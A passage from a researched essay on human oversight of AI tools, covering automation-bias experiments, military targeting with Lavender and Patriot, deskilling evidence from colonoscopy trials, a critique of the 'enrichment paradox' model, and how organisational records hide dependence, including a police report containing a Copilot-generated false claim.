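The claim therefore holds only if the office rejects the other three options, which are to slow down, train more people or check less. In battle, slowing down may mean losing, and there may be no time to train more people. But a benefits office has no competitor deciding the same appeals, so its managers can choose to work only as fast as proper checking allows, at least while budgets and waiting lists permit. People in a hurry may also check less. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) argues that a fast tempo tempts people to skip the continued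 evaluation that AI systems need. Like *Superintelligence Strategy*, the essay offers no data to support its argument.

### Slow and shallow adoption

Adoption at the Pentagon is uneven, which suggests that AI-paced work is not yet leading to more AI use everywhere. Nine months after GenAI.mil opened with an order to use it at once, about two in five of the department's staff had not logged in, by its own figures. Another official who spoke to Vincent warned against overselling "where we are in the AI journey". This official could not build agents on GenAI.mil, use it inside an email inbox or connect other software to it, and claimed to do in 20 minutes at home, with a private Claude subscription, what took four hours on government systems. The Pentagon, however, counts hundreds of thousands of agents, so access may differ from one office to another.

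Civilian use also looks shallow in official records. Jennifer Rostami of GSA said in MeriTalk's *Federal Leaders See AI Gains in Workforce Management, Procurement* (2026) that public inventories of federal AI mostly reflect jobs like summarising emails and leave out much of what agencies are experimenting with. They are therefore a poor guide to how many pilots agencies have abandoned, which would be some of the best evidence that early use can still be reversed.

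All this counts against the idea that every organisation is being swept along by AI, but we can infer less from it about particular functions. Rostami gave the example of a vision system that GSA and the Agriculture Department developed to assess the marbling of fat in meat, which has moved from experiment into production. Inspectors traditionally judged marbling themselves. If the department stopped training people to do this, it could come to depend on AI for grading meat even if it used AI for little else.

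## Whether operators notice the system's errors

A vision system that grades meat will sometimes misjudge the marbling. An inspector who knows how to grade can catch the mistake if she looks at the meat as well as the screen. Control rooms, military headquarters and benefits offices rely on the same safeguard, a person who checks the system's output before anyone acts on it. Psychologists have tested this safeguard since the 1990s, and people in their experiments miss many errors they had the means to spot. But the share they miss varies greatly between tasks, and people also reject much correct advice.

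### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output over other evidence, or to miss what the system does not flag. Operators make an error of commission when they close a valve in response to a false alarm about a burst water main, even though nearby pressure gauges read normal. They make an error of omission when those gauges show a real burst but they overlook it because no alarm sounded. Errors of omission are especially hard to prevent because nothing appears on the screen to prompt a check.

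Complacency means checking a system less often or less carefully because it has usually been right. It develops most easily when people are busy. The grid company's planners no longer have time to check every switching plan in full, so they are likely to skip whatever the AI has never got wrong. More accurate systems can therefore lead to worse checking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

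People who check can still miss an error. They may look at only part of the evidence, explain away a contradiction, or look straight at a gauge without taking in the reading. Linda Skitka, a psychologist who ran several of the early experiments, told Aviation Today (2000) that people like to take shortcuts. She and her colleagues also think that people put in less effort when they share a task with a computer, much as they do in a group, and that they tend to treat computers as authorities.

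Alberdi et al. object to calling all of this "over-reliance". They argue that the word misdescribes the causes and so leads organisations to respond with training or new procedures, which address only some of those causes. For example, telling operators to trust the system less won't help those who look at a gauge without taking in what it shows.

### Simulated cockpits

Skitka's *Automation* describes an experiment for NASA with 80 students. Each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. While doing this, they had to watch a map and several gauges, and press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the instruments were always right.

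The flights contained 100 events. The aid failed to flag six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 41 percent of the unflagged events, while students without it missed only 3 percent of them. The aided students also followed 65 percent of the wrong instructions, although the instruments contradicted them. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

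On average, the students thought the aid was about 82 percent reliable, when it was actually 94 percent reliable. They relied on it heavily even though they underrated it, so blind faith does not explain these results. This is one more reason to distinguish trust from reliance.

The aided students still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84. The totals imply that the aid gave them about 11 more correct responses on the 88 routine events, an increase of 13 percentage points, and about six fewer on the 12 events where it failed, a decrease of about 50 points. The aid is worth using if all mistakes are equally serious, but it may do far more harm than good if it fails on events such as engine fires.

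Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, even though the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of a fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running if there were no other signs.

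Pilots' own accounts of how they check are a poor guide to what they do. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots describing their decisions were likely to "remember" signs that had not been there. Their attempt to make some pilots feel accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. A public body therefore shouldn't assume that adding a signature box to a form will make its staff double-check more or make fewer errors.

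### Doctors given wrong advice

The best recent experiments with experts come mostly from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious 50 breast scans looked on the standard scale. Each scan came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

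| Radiologists | Scans rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Scans rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the scans that came with a wrong suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers the comparison sound but warns against applying the figures directly to practice, since the study didn't use a real AI system. The figures also don't show how many of the 12 scans the radiologists would have misread unaided, because every scan came with a suggestion.

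*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a study in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. Where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the inexperienced readers gave a rating of "unremarkable" 19 times out of 30 without the AI and 7 times with it. The very experienced readers gave that rating 19 times in both cases. This is encouraging for organisations that keep their experienced staff, though the numbers are small.

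Wrong advice did less damage in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which covers 560 AI-supported estimates of the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample. Experts switched to the AI's side of a 25 percent threshold 67 times. In 29 of those cases they corrected a wrong answer, and in the other 38 they changed a right answer to a wrong one. The paper reports a 7 percent rate of automation bias, which is 38 out of 560. But that total includes cases where the AI was right, so the rate at which experts followed wrong suggestions must have been higher. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it seemed to make them larger.

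The evidence is less clear for language models. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that their fluent text could make people even less inclined to check, but identified no study that tested this directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a related experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. An official can often accept an AI-drafted letter with one click, but has to rewrite the reasons to change the decision. The report also cites a study in which a chatbot that helped people write shifted their opinions towards those it suggested.

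Explaining a system's recommendations does not necessarily help operators notice its errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect.

### Friend or enemy

The largest military-themed experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), asked 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each person did ten timed rounds, with seven or ten seconds to answer. After answering, they usually received a recommendation, which could be right or wrong, from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". They could then change their answer.

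People changed their answers 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for those with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong, so these rates measure how much the advice influenced people rather than how often they made errors.

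In 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people of similar age from the earlier survey. This time they counted how often people followed wrong AI advice on the easier pictures, where anyone could check the answer against a guide. After adjustment for differences such as skill in the practice rounds, the rate was about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public. Being told that the adviser had been extensively tested made cadets nearly twice as likely to change their answer, but made almost no difference to the public.

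Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the cadets' better judgement, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The two surveys were three years apart, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. The test also could not detect errors of omission. A cadet answering ten questions for course credit is working under very different conditions from an officer near the end of a night shift.

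These rates are very different from the 65 percent in Skitka's experiment. One possible reason is that people in the aircraft test committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas Skitka's students got their instructions while busy with the joystick. The experiments differ in many other ways, so this explanation is only a guess. If it is right, a benefits official should read the file and note down her own view before she opens the AI's draft.

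### The Patriot shootdowns and Israeli targeting

In two separate incidents in 2003, Patriot air-defence missiles shot down friendly aircraft, including a Royal Air Force Tornado, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid and grew worse because of the established practice of defaulting to automated settings. The crews' deference to the machine therefore reflected their organisation's normal practice, not just inattention.

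Kahn and colleagues draw the same distinction for AI. They write that if a headquarters tells staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior commanders, not the operator's psychology. Training operators to be more sceptical would not solve that problem.

Commanders may also set a pace that leaves little time to check the system's output. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 support staff in the Iraq war. Each of the 20 presumably has to vouch for far more material than anyone in the old cell did.

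In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, Hill and Gerras, both professors at the US Army War College, predict that when decisions arrive faster than officers can make them, officers will approve recommendations in bundles, defer to the AI, or change its settings without permission so that fewer decisions reach them. A human would still formally approve each strike, but the AI would in effect be deciding. Hill and Gerras conclude that fully autonomous weapons are probably inevitable. Their essay contains no measurements, but it quotes two accounts of Lavender, a system that Israel has reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza.

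One user said he spent "20 seconds for each target" and added nothing except "a stamp of approval". An intelligence officer said another 36,000 targets were always waiting. One person would need 200 hours to review that many at 20 seconds each, or 6,000 hours, about three years of full-time work, at ten minutes each.

Kahn and colleagues think the reports that reviewers had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. Citing a *Washington Post* investigation, they say Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders would accept. The two accounts could both be partly true, since a reviewer may spend 20 seconds on a target because his commanders have accepted a high risk of error. Neither account includes the logs an outsider would need to settle the matter, which would show how long reviews took and how many wrong recommendations the reviewers rejected.

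### Rejecting good advice

People can also trust a system too little. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer one's own judgement even when the evidence favours the system, can be just as deadly as trusting it too much. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

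In an experiment by Kahn and colleagues, participants rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. Cadets and members of the public both rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of all the trials counted. The cadets were better than the public at resisting wrong advice, but no better at accepting correct advice. The researchers acknowledge that this is a loose measure of aversion to AI, because some people may simply have felt sure of their first answer.

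*AI Consilium* describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4, an early OpenAI model, did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Thom Hawkins, who works on AI for the US Army, warns that soldiers will either reject a system they don't understand or no longer be inclined to question it.

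Some of the best evidence that people can catch errors in real work comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where screeners decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20 for risk, using public records about the family. The highest-risk calls carry a "mandatory" flag, and a screener who doesn't want to investigate one needs a supervisor's approval. A software fault made some of the records come through as zeros, so the screen sometimes showed the wrong score.

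*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Screeners investigated 66 percent of all calls with a mandatory flag, and 57 percent of those flagged by mistake. They were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among calls that showed a middling score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher, and only about 30 percent of the rest.

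The screeners had several advantages. They took the calls themselves, could look up the family's records, where the correct information was still available, and had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well, which depends on whether newcomers still learn the skill. Most of the scoring errors were small, and "error" here means only that the score differed from what the model would have produced with the right data.

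The screeners do not seem to have discovered the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues say the screeners might have found it if the tool had displayed the data behind each score. People can evidently correct a system's mistakes one at a time without realising that the system itself has a fault.

### Better systems and weaker checks

Improvements in an AI system can hide a decline in how well people check it. In an invented example, an office reviews 10,000 AI outputs a year, of which 100 are wrong. Its reviewers catch 40 of the errors and let 60 through. The office then buys a better system that makes only 20 errors. The reviewers now rarely see a mistake and check less carefully, so they catch two and let 18 through.

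The public is better off, because the number of errors that get through has fallen by 70 percent. But the reviewers now catch only one error in ten, down from four in ten. If a faulty update later pushes the system back to 100 errors and the reviewers still catch a tenth of them, 90 will get through, compared with 60 under the old system.

| | Old system | Better system | Better system after a faulty update |
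|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 40 | 2 | 10 |
| Errors that get through | 60 | 18 | 90 |
| Share caught | 40% | 10% | 10% |

A manager could reasonably decide to check a better system less and use most of the review time for something else, especially if the errors are minor. If each review takes five minutes, the office spends about 833 hours a year on reviews, which is 21 hours for each error caught with the old system and 417 with the better one. But the reviewers are still useful mainly as a safeguard against a sudden deterioration, and they provide little protection if they have stopped looking closely. A legal duty to keep a human reviewer doesn't by itself raise the share of errors caught.

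The manager would also struggle to see the decline, because an office normally counts only the errors it catches. Two catches in a year could mean that reviewers caught two errors out of 20, or two out of 100. To find out, the office could slip known errors into the work, as the experimenters did. If the reviewers found only one in ten of those, they would probably be missing most of the real ones too.

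## Loss of skill, and why people may not feel it

People who rarely correct a system's output may also be getting worse at the work. At the planning desk, planners would then write even fewer plans by hand during an outage. Researchers have measured this loss of skill in only a few jobs. The best-known result, from Polish doctors who used AI to look for growths in the bowel, is disputed.

### Bainbridge's argument

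The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic reason to expect a loss of skill in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation takes over routine work and leaves people the rare, difficult cases, but people stay good at difficult cases partly by doing routine ones. In Frimpong's summary of her argument, people who no longer do routine tasks can be badly prepared when they have to step in.

Suppose an operator at a water company plans the pumping by hand 200 nights a year. On 190 nights nothing much happens, and on the other ten there is a burst main, a heatwave or a failed pump. The company then automates the ordinary nights. The operator now plans only the ten hard nights, which gives her 95 percent less practice. She also sees fewer ordinary nights, which used to help her recognise an odd one. Her job looks easier because she does less of it, but each decision left to her takes as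 much skill as before.

This doesn't prove that she will get worse. She might use the time she saves to study past emergencies, and some skills last for years without much use. Only testing people can show how fast a skill fades and which part fades first.

### Experts and newcomers

Deskilling can mean that experts lose a skill they have stopped using, or that newcomers who start out with AI may never acquire it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls the newcomers' problem "never-skilling", a term it takes from Berzin and Topol. It also describes "mis-skilling", in which people adopt the system's mistakes. For example, a benefits official who learned the job from AI summaries that often left out psychiatric reports might come to think such reports don't matter.

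A planner who wrote switching plans by hand for ten years might need a few weeks to get her speed back, while one hired after the AI arrived would need the full training, from somebody who still knows how to do the work. If the desk replaces one of its four original planners every two years, after eight years nobody there will have learned to plan by hand, even though no individual has lost any skill.

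Senior staff can also be new to parts of their work. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that a doctor with long general experience may know little about a particular condition. Similarly, a veteran grid planner may never learn to plan by hand for equipment installed after the company bought the AI.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI software can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

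Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced this software in late 2021. The centres then used it only on some days. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. Every doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

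Before the software arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, but this estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The fall is about 21 percent of the original rate, which doesn't mean that the doctors lost a fifth of their skill.

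The centres also did more examinations after the AI software arrived. The total, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022 and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The true increase was larger, since the second figure leaves out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software arrived. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, said in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the extra work could have lowered detection by leaving doctors tired or short of time. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the season and the mix of patients may have played a part.

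Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower after the software arrived. They note that the later group included more men, who have more adenomas, so if anything the rate should have risen. But they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which would have been the most direct check on whether the doctors were hurrying.

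In the same three months, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of 734 examinations. This was better than they did without it, but worse than the 28.4 percent they had managed before they had any AI, although the second difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. The doctors may have got worse, with the software making up for about half of the loss, or the heavier workload may have lowered detection both with and without AI. The results are consistent with either explanation. Budzyń and colleagues raise the possibility that, if the doctors did get worse, earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI because they compared it with doctors whose unaided work it had already weakened.

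Any loss of skill seems to have been mostly in finding the less dangerous growths. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination after the software was introduced as before, though these were rare in both periods.

It is also unclear whether the doctors lost skill or just paid less attention. Three months is a short time in which to lose an ability built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors used to AI support became less motivated and less focused when working without it. They told The Hospitalist that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior", whereas a media release on Scimex called it a reduction in doctors' ability. An organisation planning for an outage needs to know which it is, because staff can start concentrating again as soon as they know the system is down, but they cannot relearn what to look for that quickly.

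Catherine Menon, a computer scientist at the University of Hertfordshire, told the Science Media Centre that this was the first study with real-world data that "might potentially indicate" deskilling from AI in colonoscopy. Her caution seems right, because the study is not enough to establish how much skill doctors lose. It is a good reason to run a randomised trial, which Budzyń and colleagues also want.

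### The Norwegian trial

A later trial looked for the same effect and did not find it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Seven had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the other six had done more. The researchers counted the share of examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. (A polyp is any growth on the lining of the bowel, including an adenoma.)

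| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| More experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI. Pedersen and colleagues had expected this benefit to last, but the doctors seem to have learned little from the help. The group's rate was higher afterwards than at the start, but the three doctors with the lowest starting rates did few examinations in the last phase, which pushed the figure up. Almost all of the increase disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors. Among the experienced doctors, none of the changes was statistically significant.

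The two studies may not contradict each other. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the Polish effect may wear off once doctors stop using AI. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the different results don't come from rival research groups.

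Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on AI enough to lose skill, since it didn't improve their results. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. If the Polish doctors had become worse only at finding small polyps, as their steady rate for advanced adenomas might suggest, the Norwegian trial could have missed the same loss.

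The trial was also less able to detect a loss among newcomers. The three less experienced doctors with the lowest starting rates did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations after the AI was removed. Their last phase began long after their first, and ordinary experience gained in between could have hidden some decline. Still, the trial is evidence against the claim that a period of AI use inevitably leaves doctors worse at their job. The result would be reassuring for an organisation whose staff have months to readjust, but less so for one that loses its system overnight.

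### Pilots and students

Airline pilots have worked with automation far longer than doctors have worked with AI. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) reports that Casner and Schooler found pilots' hand-flying held up well, but 38 percent of the pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness, which means knowing what the aircraft is doing and what will happen next. If this is right, the difference fits Bainbridge's argument, because pilots still get some practice at the controls (5 to 15 minutes per flight, according to Park and colleagues) but leave much of the thinking to computers.

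But this summary is a weak basis for ranking the two kinds of skill. Judging by its title, the article that Park and colleagues cite for the 38 percent is about what pilots think about while the automation flies. They also cite a study by Haslbeck and Hoermann whose title says that automation "erodes fine-motor flying skills". Control room managers should therefore not assume that operators' manual skills are safe and only their judgement needs attention.

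Some of the evidence on newcomers comes from schools. Park and colleagues report on a study by Bastani and colleagues, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). Students who had unrestricted use of GPT-4 during four 90-minute sessions scored 17 percent lower in an exam without AI than students who had never had it. Another group, whose version gave hints but not answers, did no worse than the students without AI.

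These students failed to learn something that the others learned, which is different from losing a skill they already had. The result also suggests that how newcomers use AI matters at least as much as whether they use it. A trainee planner who asks AI for a finished switching plan may learn less than one who writes a plan and then asks what is wrong with it. However, the study covered only four sessions and tested students with school exams, so it is weak evidence about control rooms or apprenticeships that last years.

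### The "enrichment paradox" model

Park and colleagues try to turn such findings into a forecast. Their model describes how people's skill and their use of AI affect each other. Skill, H, runs from 0 (none) to 1 (full competence). Delegation, D, is the share of the work that people hand to AI. The AI's own capability, K, also runs from 0 to 1. At each moment, skill changes as follows:

change in H = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

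The part before the minus sign is learning. The model assumes that learning grows with the share of work that people still do themselves, 1 − D, and with the skill they already have, and that it slows as they approach full competence. The constant α sets the speed of learning, and ε is a small number, 0.01, that allows people with no skill to begin. The last part is forgetting through disuse, which rises with delegation at a speed set by β.

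Suppose skill is 0.8, α is 0.05 and β is 0.02. If people delegate a tenth of their work, learning adds about 0.007 per step and forgetting takes away about 0.002, so skill rises. If they delegate half, learning adds 0.004 and forgetting takes away 0.008, so skill falls.

Delegation changes too:

change in D = D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δD]

People delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others already delegate. The speeds of these two effects are set by γ and δ, respectively. People lose skill as they delegate, which widens the gap between them and the AI and gives them more reason to delegate.

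Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 steps at different levels of AI capability (K). People ended with skill above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but their final skill was 0.59 at a K of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. The researchers place the threshold at a K of about 0.85, where skill falls most steeply. In the simulation, a better AI leaves people much less able to do without it. The researchers call this the enrichment paradox, after a result in ecology in which a richer food supply can destabilise a population of predators and prey.

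The threshold depends heavily on how the researchers set up the simulation. In the equations alone, full skill without delegation remains stable until K reaches 1. Skill collapses earlier in the simulation because random variation pushes people towards dependence, and the researchers chose how much to add. They also started everyone at a skill of about 0.8. Since people delegate more once the AI is better than they are, a threshold of 0.85 may partly reflect that starting point. When the researchers varied other settings, the threshold ranged from about 0.82 to 0.92.

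It is also hard to place real AI systems on this scale. Park and colleagues divide a model's scores on four tests, including medical and bar exams, by those of human experts, and average the results. By this measure, GPT-4 scored 0.86 in March 2023, just above the threshold, but a lower estimate of its bar exam performance reduces the figure to 0.83, just below it. None of the four tests involves writing a safe switching plan, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that exam scores may overstate competence in real work.

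The forgetting rates are also based on little data. For each field, Park and colleagues chose the β that reproduced a single observed decline, which they could have done for almost any decline. They count the students' 17 percent as forgetting, although it was a failure to learn. They also treat the share of pilots who failed a test as the share of skill the average pilot had lost. If the pass mark were 70 and every pilot fell from 72 to 69, all would fail after losing about 4 percent of their score.

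Park and colleagues also fit the skill equation to schoolchildren's mathematics scores in 15 countries from 2003 to 2022, using the spread of the internet as the measure of delegation. The fit is close, but students did not yet have chatbots for nearly all of those years. Many other things affect school scores, and Park and colleagues accept that this comparison does not prove that technology caused the decline.

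Park and colleagues' most alarming claim is that lost skill is almost impossible to recover. They say a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI, and in one place they estimate that getting from zero to half of full skill would take about 2,000 time units. Their own equation gives a much shorter time. Even if people always learned as slowly as complete beginners, it would take only about 1,000 time units, and in the model people learn faster as they improve, about ten times as fast at a skill of 0.1 as at zero. Solving the equation with no delegation gives about 92 time units, less than half the length of the simulation in which people lost the skill. Elsewhere, they give a recovery time of 77.8.

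The model also allows for a more hopeful outcome, in which people use the time AI saves them to get better at something else. In a version with two skills, total skill rises modestly if AI can do only one of them well, but collapses if it can do both. This could explain why calculators have done little harm, but again the result follows from the model's assumptions, and nobody has observed it.

A simulation can show what would happen if people learned, forgot and delegated according to its equations, but not whether they actually do. Park and colleagues describe the threshold as a hypothesis that long-term studies have yet to test. Finding out whether skill drops suddenly or fades slowly would require measuring the same people's unaided skill over several years, with AI of different quality. The Norwegian trial measured doctors' skill after removing the AI and found no lasting loss, but those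 doctors had handed over only part of one task, so it barely tests a model of near-total delegation.

### Why a loss is hard to feel

If the Polish doctors did get worse, they would have had trouble noticing. Each did an average of 34 examinations without AI in the three months after it arrived. At the old rate, a doctor would have found adenomas in about ten of those patients, and at the new rate in about eight. Chance often produces a difference of two. Doctors also get no sign at the time that they have missed an adenoma, and because most of the doctors' rates fell, comparing results with a colleague might not have helped.

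People may not notice that they are losing a skill if AI keeps their results good. A planner who signs 15 sound plans a day has good reason to feel competent, although those plans are little evidence of how well she could write one without AI. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, ask whether AI could speed up the loss of skill, or hold back learning, without people noticing. Their paper is theoretical, and they note that there is little research on how AI assistants affect their users' skills. Neither colonoscopy study reports what the doctors thought of their own unaided performance, so we can't tell from these studies whether they noticed a change.

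In METR's 2025 trial, programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. This is the clearest evidence that experts can misjudge how AI affects their work. The trial is weak evidence of how today's tools affect speed, but the mistake still matters because speed can be timed, which makes it easier to judge than skill. If experts can misjudge their speed, they may also fail to notice a loss of skill. That is an inference, because the trial did not test whether the programmers had become worse at working without AI.

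*Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) cites research suggesting that people struggle to judge the limits of their own expertise, and so make poor decisions about what to delegate. Newcomers probably find this hardest. An expert may remember how the work used to feel and notice that it has become harder. Someone who has always worked with AI has no earlier performance to compare with, and may mistake the system's ability for their own.

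People can also underestimate themselves. Ahmed and colleagues describe workers who gradually lose confidence in their own expertise because the AI's conclusions look so well supported. Frimpong, citing a 2018 study by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, writes that reduced confidence in human decisions, a shortage of skilled staff and the loss of unwritten know-how may remain after an organisation removes a system. A planner might therefore say she couldn't manage without the AI when she would be back to her old speed within a week. Staff may overestimate or underestimate their ability when a manager asks whether they could still do the work by hand.

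## Why an organisation's own records may not show dependence

A manager who can't rely on staff to judge their own skill might check the organisation's records. These show how much work gets done, which software the organisation uses, who approved each decision and what procedure staff are supposed to follow. They can all be accurate and still give no sign of dependence. They may not even show who uses AI, as an English police force and two US federal judges discovered in 2025.

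### Performance figures

The grid company's monthly report would show its planning desk producing 60 switching plans a day. Four planners and an AI system produce these together, so output per planner would look nearly four times as high as when ten planners did the job. The report would not show how many plans the four could write without the AI, or whether that number is falling as they get out of practice.

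*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* uses the term "capability masking" for cases where managers take such output as proof that the organisation no longer needs the skill behind it. Wages are among the most visible costs in a firm's accounts, so a hiring freeze shows up as a saving almost at once. Judgement, informal checking and knowledge of why a system works as it does are hard to measure, and firms often learn their value only when something breaks. The paper does not measure masking, but the planning desk shows that it can happen even when every figure in the report is correct.

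Joint figures are the right ones for judging the service, because a repair crew needs a safe plan regardless of who wrote it. But to learn what the planners could do alone, the company needs some results from work without AI. The Polish researchers could detect a possible decline among doctors only because the centres still did some colonoscopies without the software, which gave the researchers results to compare.

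### Inventories and undeclared use

An organisation can fairly easily list the AI systems it has bought, but the list may well miss AI features inside other products. Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, forbids his staff to use generative AI for legal research or drafting. Yet in a letter to the courts' administrative office, Neals (2025) points out that common research tools now include AI functions that nobody can avoid. The tool that checks citations for his chambers also contains AI, although he tells his clerks to verify its work.

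An organisation's records could also miss undeclared use, where staff use AI in official work without the knowledge of those responsible for it. Solicitors Journal's *AI under the radar* describes staff increasingly using AI without oversight or training. A ban may reduce such use, but it also gives staff a reason to hide what remains. If an office has come to rely on a chatbot for its reports and no manager knows, its emergency plan won't cover losing the chatbot, and the first sign of trouble may be late reports.

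Even a well-known tool can be hard to trace, and US officials have given conflicting accounts of Claude's removal from the Pentagon's systems in 2026.

### The West Midlands Police case

In October 2025 a safety group convened by Birmingham City Council in England barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from their team's match at Aston Villa on 6 November. The group acted on advice from West Midlands Police, whose view of the fans rested largely on disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier.

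Police commanders first briefed the safety group on 7 October. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026), a later review by Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, found the main briefing that day broadly accurate. On 9 October the group's chair asked for a clearer rationale. A commander replied the next day with a letter that exaggerated the Maccabi fans' part in the violence. Some of its contents came from an AI search, according to *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs on the Home Affairs Committee. The group banned the fans on 16 October.

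After heavy public criticism, the group met again on 24 October to reconsider, and the police gave it a written report. The report repeated claims from the letter and stated that Maccabi's last match in Britain had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. That match never took place, and Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, had generated the false claim in response to a search.

Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the report. The police wrote, for example, that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river. Dutch officers told his inspectors that the only person in the water was a Maccabi supporter, apparently thrown into a canal by a pro-Palestinian group. The report also gave the number of police deployed as 5,000, but the Dutch commanders said it was 1,200. The AI did not produce all of these errors. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, described the figure of 5,000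 as a "professional assumption".

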